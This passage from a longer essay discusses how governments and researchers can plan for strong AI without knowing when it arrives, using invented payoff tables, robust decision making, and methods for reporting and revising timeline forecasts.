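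The first reason has grown stronger since Karnofsky wrote, around 2021. Standing panels, forecasting groups and regular surveys now make up something like a field, but its members disagree by decades, and waiting for them to agree may take until strong AI arrives. The second reason is weaker, since an idea that becomes popular attracts believers and investors as well as critics. The third alone would justify attention to many fringe ideas, but Karnofsky limits it to people who have looked into the arguments as far as they reasonably can and found no flaw except the lack of a consensus.

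The burden of proof also depends on what someone is asking for. A government that wants to ban a product should have to present more evidence than a foundation that wants to pay for a study, but people who dismiss a claim for lack of evidence hold both to the highest standard.

### The costs

The most obvious harm is that nobody prepares. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that if we knew aliens would land in thirty years, we would start thinking about it today. Anyone who thought it was too early to act would need a schedule of what to start and when. People who dismiss strong AI seldom have one. Yudkowsky also noticed in MIRI's early days that people who planned to donate "next year" often still had the same plan a year later. He recommends that anyone who sincerely intends to work on the safety of advanced AI later spend a couple of hours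 every six months writing down their best plan and publish it, however bad it is. The harm from delay depends on the decision, but some preparations, such as training researchers, can't be rushed at the end.

Dismissal also stops people from collecting the evidence they say is missing. When Szilard wanted to find out whether splitting uranium releases neutrons, he needed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium. His wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was that it would work, but only the experiment could make him sure. He borrowed the money from a less wealthy friend, and once he had the radium, he and a colleague saw the neutrons in a single afternoon. Similarly, longer tests and field studies of real work would help to show whether strong AI is near, but a funder who has already decided that it isn't will see little reason to pay for them.

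Lastly, nothing before strong AI itself could prove the dismissive position wrong if chess, Go, conversation and Olympiad mathematics each count for nothing once AI has mastered them, and only an agreed sign will do. As a remedy, one reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested asking researchers in surveys what their personal fire alarm would be, and another would also ask how much warning it would give. Someone who answered "when an AI holds down an ordinary office job for a year, and I'd expect strong AI about five years after that" would have replaced dismissal with a forecast of late arrival that other people could check.

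## Deciding without knowing the date

Governments, companies and foundations have to decide what to do this year without knowing when strong AI will arrive. They can often still choose well, but they need a rough idea of how likely an early arrival is and how badly each plan would turn out if they were wrong about the timing.

### Three plans

Suppose a government is considering three ways to prepare. It could act fully now, with strict laws, a large testing agency and a national retraining scheme, all designed around today's AI. It could act in stages, hiring experts and opening a small agency now, and agreeing on what would make it go further. Or it could wait until more is known. The invented payoffs below measure, in points, how well each plan turns out after subtracting its costs.

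| Plan | Arrival within 5 years | In 5–20 years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act fully now | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Act in stages | 50 | 65 | 55 |
| Wait | 0 | 60 | 80 |

Acting fully now is best if strong AI comes soon, and waiting would then be useless. If strong AI comes late, waiting is best, because a government that acted now would have spent twenty years paying for rules and agencies that may no longer fit the technology.

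A plan's expected value is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. If the three periods have probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%, the expected value of acting in stages is

0.2 × 50 + 0.4 × 65 + 0.4 × 55 = 58

With other beliefs, another plan can win.

| Probabilities of the three periods | Act fully now | Act in stages | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 42 | **58** | 56 |
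| 60%, 30%, 10% | **59** | 55 | 26 |
| 5%, 25%, 70% | 30 | 57 | **71** |

So the forecast matters, but it can be very rough. If the probability of the middle period stays at 40% and the rest is divided between early and late, acting in stages is best whenever the chance of arrival within five years is between about 17% and 49%. Two officials who put that chance at 20% and 45% should choose the same plan, even though they disagree a lot about AI. So should someone who gives a range of probabilities, as long as the whole range falls between those limits.

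The exact year matters even less. Sarma and colleagues think it makes little practical difference whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030, and both years are in the same column of this table. That is probably right for a government building an agency, but not for a researcher choosing between a one-year and a three-year project.

### Rules that use no probabilities

A government that can't agree on any probabilities could use maximin, which means choosing the plan with the best worst case. The worst payoffs are 20 for acting fully now, 50 for acting in stages and 0 for waiting, so under maximin the government would act in stages.

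A planner could also compare plans by regret, the gap between a plan's payoff and the best payoff any plan would have earned in the same period. Under minimax regret, the planner chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

| Plan | Regret if within 5 years | If in 5–20 years | If later | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act fully now | 0 | 15 | 60 | 60 |
| Act in stages | 20 | 0 | 25 | **25** |
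| Wait | 70 | 5 | 0 | 70 |

This rule also leads to acting in stages, but both rules have faults. Maximin depends only on the worst case, however unlikely. A government that gave early arrival a 5% chance, as in the last row of the table of beliefs, would still act in stages under maximin, and would score about 14 points lower on average than if it waited.

Adding a bad option can change which plan minimax regret recommends. For example, a gamble on late arrival might pay −10, 0 and 130. With the first set of probabilities, its expected value is only 50, and its largest regret is 80, so neither rule would choose it. But adding it raises the largest regret of acting in stages from 25 to 75, while that of waiting stays at 70, so minimax regret now recommends waiting. It is hard to see why the presence of a bad option should make waiting a better choice.

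Invented payoffs can be chosen to make any plan win, and these favour acting in stages because they assume that a small, early start is useful by itself. Suppose instead that a half-built agency reassures the public but catches nothing, so that acting in stages earns only 5 points if strong AI arrives within five years. The expected value of acting in stages then falls to 49, and waiting has the highest expected value, while under maximin or minimax regret the best choice would be to act fully now. A real government therefore has to check that its first steps would do some good even if no others followed, which may be easier to find out than when strong AI will arrive.

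### What the date would be worth

If the government could learn in advance which period strong AI will arrive in, it would always choose the best plan for that period. Its expected payoff would be

0.2 × 70 + 0.4 × 65 + 0.4 × 80 = 72

That is 14 points more than the 58 it expects from acting in stages. The 14 points are the value of information, the most it should give up to learn the period.

Most of this value comes from learning whether strong AI will arrive within five years. If the government learned only that, it would act fully now if the answer were yes and wait otherwise. Its expected payoff would be 70, so the answer is worth 12 of the 14 points. Learning whether strong AI will arrive in 2040 or 2060 would add very little.

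Real research is never that reliable. Suppose a study gives the right answer to the five-year question 80% of the time. If it points to an early arrival, the probability rises from 20% to 50%, and acting in stages is still narrowly the best plan. If it points the other way, the probability falls to about 6% and the government can wait. The study is worth 4.4 points, all of it from cases where it lets the government wait. It wouldn't be worth waiting for if doing nothing in the meantime lost the government more than 4.4 points.

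In his 2013 essay for MIRI, Muehlhauser argued that information about when AI will arrive is highly valuable to the whole species, since an arrival in a few decades calls for completely different policies than one in a few thousand years. He thought people should admit their ignorance and then try to reduce it. His suggestions, taken from research on forecasting, included giving probabilities that others can grade, comparing one's forecasts with group averages, and listing signs that would show the world was moving towards each scenario.

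By contrast, some campaigners for a pause in AI development think the time for refining forecasts is over, because people have known for years that the danger is too great and too close. They say a project is too fragile if the latest forecast can change whether it looks worthwhile. They have also seen people abandon projects that would have produced useful results around 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which turned out to be worse. Other people working on AI risk reply that most officials have not spent years following the subject, and that careful forecasts have persuaded some of them to take it seriously.

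The campaigners are right that much of the discussion about dates wouldn't change anyone's plans. But the case for a pause depends on the date more than they suggest. If strong AI is forty years away, a pause that starts now might deprive people of decades of better medicine and cheaper services, so someone has to judge how likely a date that distant is. Muehlhauser's argument was also stronger in 2013, when serious people still defended estimates of thousands of years. The most valuable question left is whether strong AI could arrive within a few years, and AI companies have the best evidence on that.

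### Testing a plan against many futures

In 1982 a British task force took weeks to sail to the Falkland Islands, which Argentina had seized. Both sides' forces were known, and RAND had detailed computer simulations of combat. Skeptical colleagues challenged the simulations' advocates to predict the war. The advocates declined, saying the models were for insight, not prediction. The skeptics asked what an insight was worth from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

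Robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert's group developed at RAND, is a good way to plan without knowing the date. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe it as running the usual analysis backward. The usual analysis starts with a forecast and looks for a plan to suit it. In robust decision making, analysts start with a plan and model it under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions to find out where it fails and what the failures have in common. Then they change the plan and test it again. The aim is a robust strategy, one that does acceptably across many plausible futures, even if another plan would do better in any one of them.

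Their clearest case is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California. In 2005 it planned to meet growing demand with 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but it had not considered climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 simulated futures running to 2030. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate, which happened in about 120 of the futures.

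The analysts had varied six uncertain factors, and three of them together explained the failures. The plan failed when rain and snow decreased by at least 10%, the amount of water soaking into the ground dropped by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. If any one of these didn't happen, the plan did reasonably well. The agency no longer had to argue about the climate in general, because it knew which combination of changes threatened its plan.

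RAND then tried an adaptive version, in which the agency would take the same first steps, compare projected supply and demand every five years, and do more if the gap grew past a set limit. Failures fell from about 120 to about 30. The agency eventually chose an adaptive plan that also expanded recycling and stored more water from wet years. That plan failed in 25 futures, and even constituents who doubted climate change could support it.

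Testing many assumptions can also expose one that nobody had noticed. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies had found that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 factors, including the size of that payment, and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money under almost any other assumption about what Congress would pay, and Congress renewed it.

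A government could examine its AI plans in the same way, starting with the assumptions each plan depends on. A plan to test every powerful model before release assumes that companies will give testers access, that tests will reveal dangerous abilities, and that a model will do little harm before its release. The plan might work well even if strong AI arrives in three years. But if a company first uses strong AI privately for a year to build something stronger, the plan could fail even if strong AI takes fifteen years to arrive. A long delay between private use and release threatens this plan whatever the date. Officials could track that delay, require companies to report private use, and prepare a power to inspect in case they don't.

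### Whether the probabilities come back

Critics of this approach can object that choosing which futures to simulate brings probabilities back in. Someone decided that those 200 climates were worth simulating and that one in which California becomes a rainforest was not. Most readers will also read "120 of 200" as a 60% chance of failure.

The objection also applies to the invented table. If the government leaves out arrival within five years because it seems far-fetched, the largest regret from waiting drops from 70 to 5, and waiting becomes the best plan by a wide margin. Leaving out a column has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. The result also depends on the definition of "acceptable". If 50 points is acceptable, only acting in stages is acceptable in all three periods. If the standard is 60, waiting is acceptable in two periods and each of the other plans in only one.

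I think this objection is correct, though Lempert's group has a partial answer. They bring in probabilities only at the end, to ask what people would have to believe to prefer one plan to another. In the table, someone who gives the middle period a 40% chance would have to put early arrival below about 17% to prefer waiting. Officials who could never agree on a probability may still agree that it is above 17%, which is precise enough to rule out waiting.

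A bigger difficulty with AI is that nobody has a reasonably good model of how a testing agency or a licensing law would change the outcome when strong AI arrives. RAND could simulate the water plan because people understand reasonably well how rain fills an aquifer. Thousands of AI simulations built on invented relationships would mostly reflect the guesses of whoever invented them. For now, listing a plan's assumptions and asking which could fail is probably more useful than running simulations.

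### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. These outcomes correspond to the 20 and the 0 in the table of payoffs.

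The previous year's edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), applied the dilemma to the risk that people lose control of AI. If the risk is substantial, reducing it will take a lot of technical work and institution-building in advance. But policymakers also have to weigh the cost of preparing and the possibility that the risk never materialises. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) applied the dilemma to a state government. It recommends some measures that do not directly regulate the industry, such as encouraging insurance, which could give companies a reason to care about harm to the public. Insurers would also want to know how often things go wrong, so this could produce some of the missing evidence.

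People often respond to this dilemma by arguing that preparing too little could be a disaster, while preparing too much only wastes some money. Sarma and colleagues write that if transformative AI comes in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. They add that if it comes in 2050, a government that prepared early will have built testing capacity and trained experts sooner than necessary, but both will still be useful.

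However, premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source development and discourage research. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. The argument that a possible catastrophe justifies spending also sets no limit on how much to spend.

Each side seems right about some measures. The asymmetry is a good argument for a testing laboratory, which costs little and is useful whenever strong AI arrives. It is a much weaker argument for a ban or a licensing system, which could do great harm if introduced too early. Sarma and colleagues likewise recommend starting with investments that are useful whatever the date, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination.

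Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar reasoning to national security in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that the United States should prioritise measures that avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AGI takes, and keep its long-term options open. These measures include making the AI industry more resilient and developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Frelinger and Mueller recommend neither racing to AGI nor holding it back.

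### Safety measures for any date

Google DeepMind has built uncertainty about the date into its research plans. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list "uncertain timelines" among the five assumptions behind the company's approach. They find it plausible that AI will match at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks by 2030. But they are highly uncertain about the date, because existing forecasts disagree widely and technology is hard to forecast.

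Shah and colleagues conclude that their safety measures should be "anytime" ones, which the company can put in place quickly whenever it needs them. Most of these fit into the way companies already train and run AI. For example, a company can train a model to refuse harmful requests, monitor what users ask it to do, and restrict the riskiest abilities to vetted users. The plan leaves out more fundamental research that might provide much stronger guarantees but could take many years.

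This is a sensible choice for a company that might have strong AI in four years. But if strong AI takes twenty years, the fundamental research would have time to succeed, so somebody needs to start it now. One company can reasonably leave that to universities and other funders. If every company and funder made the same choice, the whole field would be relying on strong AI arriving early.

Shah and colleagues' plan can work for almost any arrival date, but it depends heavily on how strong AI is built. They say they assume that AI will keep improving through more computing power, more data and better algorithms. If that approach stalls, much of their work loses its relevance, but much of the danger also recedes, at least for a while. If a different approach replaces it, they will have to rethink many of their plans. They also rely on AI improving without sudden large jumps, so that they can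 test each measure on a slightly weaker system first.

### What should trigger the next step

A staged plan needs a way to decide when to move to the next stage. Sarma and colleagues match the timing to the type of policy. Security measures should respond to what AI can do, even before anyone sells it, because a model that helps design a dangerous pathogen is a problem as soon as it exists. Support for research and training should continue whatever the forecasts say, since stopping and restarting it is expensive. Help for workers can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages, but the government has to prepare it in advance, because expanding unemployment insurance can take years of legislation and mass layoffs might happen faster.

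They also suggest that planners should reconsider any assumption that strong AI is far off if AI either completes software projects of several weeks without help or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

It may be difficult to tell when either trigger has happened. Two weeks of work is about 80 hours, or 2.7 doublings beyond Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. At the doubling times METR has published, the trend reaches 80 hours between autumn 2026 and summer 2027. But 80 hours is well beyond what METR can reliably measure, so AI could pass this point without anyone being able to show it. The other trigger depends on what counts as research. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's merged code, but people may still choose most of the experiments.

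Sarma and colleagues themselves warn against letting such events trigger an automatic response. AI has already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, and none of these events alone changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to specify in advance, and people argue about what it means once AI has crossed it.

This caution is reasonable, but if every threshold leads only to another discussion, a staged plan can turn into waiting. The water agency avoided this by fixing both the date of each review and the size of the gap that would require action. A government could make a similar commitment without deciding its response in advance. For example, it could require a public review within 60 days of a trigger, with the more cautious policy taking effect unless ministers explain in writing why it shouldn't. Someone outside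 the AI companies would also have to judge whether the trigger had occurred.

### Projects that take years

Ord has applied the same reasoning to personal and institutional plans, starting with two mistakes he expects governments to make. One is to hear that many dates are credible and choose the most convenient one. He compares this to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The experts also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt, so the mayor carries on as if it won't.

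The other mistake is to wait for the uncertainty to clear up. Ord thinks it probably won't until the events are already happening, when only the crudest responses will be possible. Waiting is therefore a decision to rely on those responses. It has its own row and worst case in the invented table, like any other plan.

Ord also thinks that people who already work on AI risk may be giving up too easily on slow projects, such as founding a research field, completing a PhD or writing a book. He once thought AI was too close for him to write another book. By his estimate, a book takes about five years from the first plan to having a real effect. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. If the book is worthless in that case and keeps its full value otherwise, its expected value is

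0.8 × *V*

where *V* is what it would be worth if there were certainly enough time. The book loses only a fifth of its value, so it is still the better choice if it would do at least 25% more good than something that pays off immediately.

The calculation slightly overstates the book's value, because a book's influence doesn't all arrive in the fifth year. If the benefits are spread evenly over the ten years after that, the book keeps about 60% of its value on a rough reading of Ord's forecast. It loses more under earlier forecasts. For someone who thinks transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving within five years, the book keeps at most 40% of its value, so they should write it only if it would do at least two and a half times as much good as the immediate alternative.

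Ord also concedes that work on AI safety and governance may be worth more now than later, because few people currently do it. If that doubles the value of immediate work, the book has to be two and a half times as good even on his own forecast. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after these adjustments. The best option is often several times better than the next one, so it can still be the best after a large discount.

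One example from his own career is Giving What We Can, which he and the philosopher William MacAskill founded in 2009 and which asks people to donate part of their income. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members, and he thinks they have done thousands of times as much good as he could have done alone. But he chose an organisation that succeeded, and most slow projects don't grow like that.

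Late arrival also changes which projects make sense. If transformative AI comes in 2028, the leading companies and the American president will probably be much the same as when Ord wrote. By 2035, a financial crash might have removed those companies, and China might be making its own advanced chips. Ord therefore suggests that people planning for later dates put less effort into projects that depend on particular companies or politicians, and avoid making statements that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for ten years.

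### Giving early arrival extra weight

Ord agrees that most of the world should prepare for an early arrival more than its probability alone would suggest, because that is when people will be least ready. To see how far this argument goes, suppose the stakes are three times higher if strong AI arrives within five years, so that every payoff in that column of the invented table triples. With the first set of probabilities, the expected values become 70 for acting fully now, 78 for acting in stages and 56 for waiting. Waiting looks much worse than before, but acting in stages is still the best plan. Acting fully now overtakes it only if the early payoffs are more than five times their original size.

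Any extra weight given to early arrival because of its stakes belongs in the payoffs. Someone who also raises the probability of early arrival "to be safe" counts the same concern twice, and her forecast no longer matches what she believes.

Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a research note from January 2026, examines how much extra weight early arrival should get. It uses "leverage" to mean how much good a given effort can do if strong AI arrives at a certain time. The weight on each arrival time should be its probability multiplied by its leverage. Two obvious reasons to expect higher leverage from early arrival are that fewer people would be working on the problem and that AI would be more likely to escape human control.

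But people who plan for later dates have time to build up money, staff and knowledge. The note puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, at 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would grow roughly two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. The researchers also estimate that, provided people keep control of AI, the future will be 30–50% more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if this happens by 2027. Their main reason is that a very early arrival makes it more likely that a few people seize power.

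Their conclusions depend on who is acting. Researchers and policy experts who can start immediately probably have the most leverage if strong AI comes within a few years. Funders may have more if it takes closer to ten years, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well quickly. People who want to improve the world after strong AI, assuming that humans keep control, may have the most if it takes more than ten years. The researchers call the note rough, and the estimates of how good different futures would be are especially speculative. Still, their case that no single multiplier suits everyone is convincing.

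A commenter on Ord's essay for Forethought gives a better reason to lean towards early dates. Work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if strong AI comes late, while work aimed at a late arrival is less useful if it comes early. For example, a method for monitoring today's AI can be the basis of a better one in 2035, but a PhD that is only half finished when strong AI arrives in 2028 doesn't help much.

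This is often true of technical research and less often of politics. A public campaign built on an early date can lose credibility, as critics of *AI 2027*'s title warned, and a law written hastily around today's models may be hard to repeal. Someone who wants to plan mainly for early arrival can do so most safely by choosing work that would still be worth doing if strong AI arrives late.

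## How to report an uncertain forecast and revise it

Forecasters usually have to describe a whole distribution in a sentence or two. Most give the median year, which most readers misinterpret.

### What a single year leaves out

When Ord wrote his essay for Forethought, the median of Kokotajlo's older curve was four years away. Ord argues that almost everyone would hear "4 years" as roughly "between 3 and 5 years". He thinks most people take a named year as the moment when they may start complaining that nothing has happened, rather than as the median, as academics may hope.

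Three to five years from early 2026 means early 2029 to early 2031. That period falls within the next presidential term, and Kokotajlo gave only a 35% chance that strong AI would arrive at any point in that term. A listener would therefore be almost sure that it would arrive between early 2029 and early 2031, when Kokotajlo thought it at least 65% likely that it would not.

Ord imagines explaining the same curve to a smart policymaker, who replies that the forecaster has no idea when strong AI will arrive. The policymaker points out that it could come next year or six presidential terms from now, with a 1 in 5 chance of falling outside even that range. Ord admits that "no idea" understates what the forecast tells us, but he thinks it is a much better summary than "4 years".

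Ord thinks that single numbers make people seem to disagree more than they do. Those who talk about short timelines often mean that AI could transform the world within a few years, a possibility that matters even if it's unlikely. People with more conservative forecasts say that 10 to 20 years is more likely than a few. Ord's own distribution is consistent with both claims.

A minister who hears "no idea" may do nothing, or may pick whichever date suits her, as Ord himself expects many to do. The answer also leaves out useful information. Kokotajlo's curve put 63% of the probability before January 2033, which is a strong reason not to rely on a plan that needs until 2035 to finish.

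This is a good objection to the words "no idea", but it doesn't justify going back to a single year. In one sentence, a forecaster can give probabilities for dates the listener already plans around, which leaves no single year to put in a headline. For Kokotajlo's curve, those would be about 1 in 4 before the next presidential term, 5 in 8 before that term ends, and 1 in 4 after January 2037.

Headlines caused trouble for Kokotajlo when he moved his forecast later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". In January 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* listed mistakes in several of these reports. Some implied that the group had once been confident of 2027. Others treated the date on the group's website as Kokotajlo's,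 although the default settings were his colleague Eli Lifland's.

Some people also compared the old mode with a new median. The 2027 mode is about three years earlier than the median of about 2030 that Kokotajlo gave in November 2025. But his median in April 2025 was 2028, so it had moved by only about two years. The forecasters accepted part of the blame for the confusion because they had not reported their old medians very prominently.

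### Likelihood and confidence

One reader of that post suggested that the group use a fixed vocabulary for probabilities. The best-known example comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. Its 2010 guidance for authors has two scales, one of which describes how likely an outcome is.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
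| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The other scale describes confidence in the finding, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by rating the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement across the evidence and among experts (low, medium or high).

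A statement about strong AI in this form might read:

> If no government deliberately slows development, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is about as likely as not (33–66%) to exist by the end of 2035. Confidence in this forecast is low because evidence is limited and agreement is low.

The likelihood is only an example, and many forecasters would choose another band. The confidence level is easier to defend. The evidence is limited because nobody has observed how much computing power or how long a time horizon corresponds to strong AI. Agreement is low because serious forecasts differ by decades.

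Low confidence means that new evidence could change the probability a lot, not that the outcome is less likely. For example, one toss of an untested coin can greatly change the probability of heads on the next toss. Stating low confidence is essential here because IPCC authors may leave out the confidence level when it is high. A reader used to their reports could therefore assume that "about as likely as not", given without a confidence level, rests on good evidence.

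The bands are too coarse for some decisions. In the invented example of a government with three plans, acting in stages was best if the chance of an early arrival was between about 17% and 49%. "About as likely as not" includes chances both above and below 49%, so an official would still need the numerical probability.

Readers also misjudge probability words. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu and colleagues asked volunteers to read sentences from the panel's reports and give the probabilities they thought the authors meant. Their answers were too close to 50%, even when they could consult the official definitions. In 2014 Budescu and colleagues found the same in 24 countries, but readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the words. That is why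 the sample statement includes "(33–66%)".

### What a usable forecast contains

Readers can use a forecast and check it later if it defines the event, gives a probability distribution and states its conditions. The forecaster should also separate data, extrapolation and judgement, and say what would change the forecast. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update does nearly all of this for the automation of programming, so most of the examples below come from it.

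| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | The leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Distribution | Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters: 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Conditions | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible |
| Data | In surveys, Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months |
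| Extrapolation | The speed-up keeps growing exponentially |
| Judgement | Employees probably overestimate it, and the true figure is about 2 times |
| What would change it (invented) | A speed-up still below 4 times at the end of 2027 would move the date later |

Separating judgement from data matters because judgement can do most of the work. The group's simplest model takes the speed-up minus one, so that no speed-up counts as zero, and assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate. If *U*₀ is the speed-up now, *U*₁ the speed-up at which AI could replace the programmers, and *T* the doubling time, then

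time to arrival = *T* × log₂((*U*₁ − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 now and 20 at arrival, with a doubling time of 5 months. That gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes only the present speed-up.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Months to arrival | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | Low end of a METR study | 44 | Spring 2030 |
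| 1.2 times | High end of the same study | 33 | Spring 2029 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's judgement | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 times | Anthropic's employee survey | 13 | Autumn 2027 |

METR thought its figures were too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part in the study. Kokotajlo thought the employees' figure was too high. His compromise is reasonable, but other reasonable ones move the date by a year or more, and someone who reads only "2028" can't know this.

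The forecasters also acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views when they chose their numbers. They tried to choose them before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the simple model's results when he set his. This makes the agreement between the group's three methods a little less reassuring.

A forecast can also change substantially depending on the conditions it assumes. Before August, the group had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of the forecasters assumed that they did not. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report, in their introduction to a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, that his team gives a 5–20% chance to an international slowdown of the kind it recommends. If strong AI has a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date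 without such a slowdown, and no chance with one, the overall chance is between 40% and 47.5%.

The most common omission from a forecast is a statement of what would change it. A reader of the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates were not converging and asked which milestones would settle their differences. Lifland discussed how best to measure the gap and agreed that the situation was "somewhat concerning", but he named no milestones.

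Muehlhauser's 2013 essay for MIRI includes a proposal from the psychologist Philip Tetlock that people who disagree should agree in advance on tests and on how much each side must change its beliefs after each result. Tetlock expected this to make them more modest, because they would soon find out whether they were wrong.

Suppose a forecaster gives strong AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035. She says she would move to 60% if an AI system held down an ordinary office job for a year before the end of 2028, and gives that a 20% chance. She has then also committed herself to what she must believe if it doesn't happen:

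0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × *x* = 0.3

which gives *x* = 22.5%. If she plans to stay at 30% after a failure, her numbers are inconsistent.

### When to revise

A forecaster should not expect her probability that strong AI will arrive by a given date to rise or fall on average. Today's probability has to equal the average of her possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she is sure that next month's news will raise her probability from 30% to at least 40%, she should report at least 40% now.

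She may still expect to lower her forecast more often than she raises it. In the office-job example, her forecast has an 80% chance of falling by 7.5 points and a 20% chance of rising by 30, so the expected change is zero.

This rule applies to the probability of arrival by a fixed date, not to the median arrival date. Under Laplace's rule, counting from 1956, the median in 2026 is 2097. If 2027 begins without strong AI, the median moves to 2099, and it moves another two years later for each further year without strong AI. A perfectly consistent forecaster can predict these shifts. The small chance each year that strong AI does arrive offsets them, so a median that keeps moving later is not in itself a sign of bad forecasting.

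More evidence does not always make a forecaster more certain. Someone asked on the AI Futures Project's blog whether another year of data should reduce uncertainty about when AI will automate coding. The reply was that it should on average, but uncertainty could easily grow. If progress looked slower, the forecast would spread over more of the later years, when computing power and the number of researchers will probably be growing more slowly.

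### A test for a series of revisions

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this connection between changing one's mind and becoming more certain into a test, in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no event by *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest, at 0.25, when the probability is 50%, and zero when the answer is known. They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares. For someone who updates correctly,

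average of Σ(*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ)² = average of [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) − *p*ₙ(1 − *p*ₙ)]

where *p*₀ is the first probability and *p*ₙ the last. In the office-job example, both sides come to 0.0225.

Suppose a forecaster's probability of strong AI by 2035 goes from 0.5 to 0.3, then to 0.6, then to 0.4.

| Change | Square of the change |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.3 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.04 |
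| Total movement | 0.17 |

Her uncertainty has fallen by only 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24. She has changed her mind a lot but learned almost nothing, as people do when they overreact to each piece of news.

But the equation holds only on average, and she may have received strong evidence that pointed in different directions. If a hundred of her forecasts on unrelated questions moved this much for so little gain in certainty, that would be strong evidence that she overreacts to new evidence. A pattern of too little movement would suggest that she reacts too weakly.

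### Metaculus on "weakly general AI"

Forecasters on Metaculus predict when a single AI system will pass a set of tests, including a Turing test and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The site calls such a system "weakly general AI". The site's median of about 2033 is for a harder target. The median forecast for weakly general AI moved from April 2027 to November 2027, and in late July 2026 it was August 2028.

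Two shifts in the same direction are weak evidence that the forecasters started too early and have been correcting themselves too slowly, since the second would match the first half the time by chance. The passing of time may also explain much of the change. A forecaster who thought the event had the same chance of happening each month, if it had not happened already, would always put the median the same distance ahead. After 16 months without an arrival, that forecaster's median would be 16 months later.

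Augenblick and Rabin's test can't settle the matter using the medians, because it needs probabilities for one fixed date and the medians give a different date each time. Metaculus keeps the full distributions, so someone could take the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from each and run the test on those. Even then, the test would cover only one question, and the question's wording may matter more than AI's abilities, since it requires somebody to run the specified tests on one system and perhaps nobody will.

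### The AI Futures Project's medians

The AI Futures Project has published a much fuller record. The dates below are medians for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, though some of the older forecasts used looser definitions. The April 2026 figures come from subtracting the shift of about a year and a half that the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported.

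| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In August 2026 both forecasts moved slightly earlier. The November update gave a 35–65% chance of arrival before 2028, which puts the group's median around the end of 2027.

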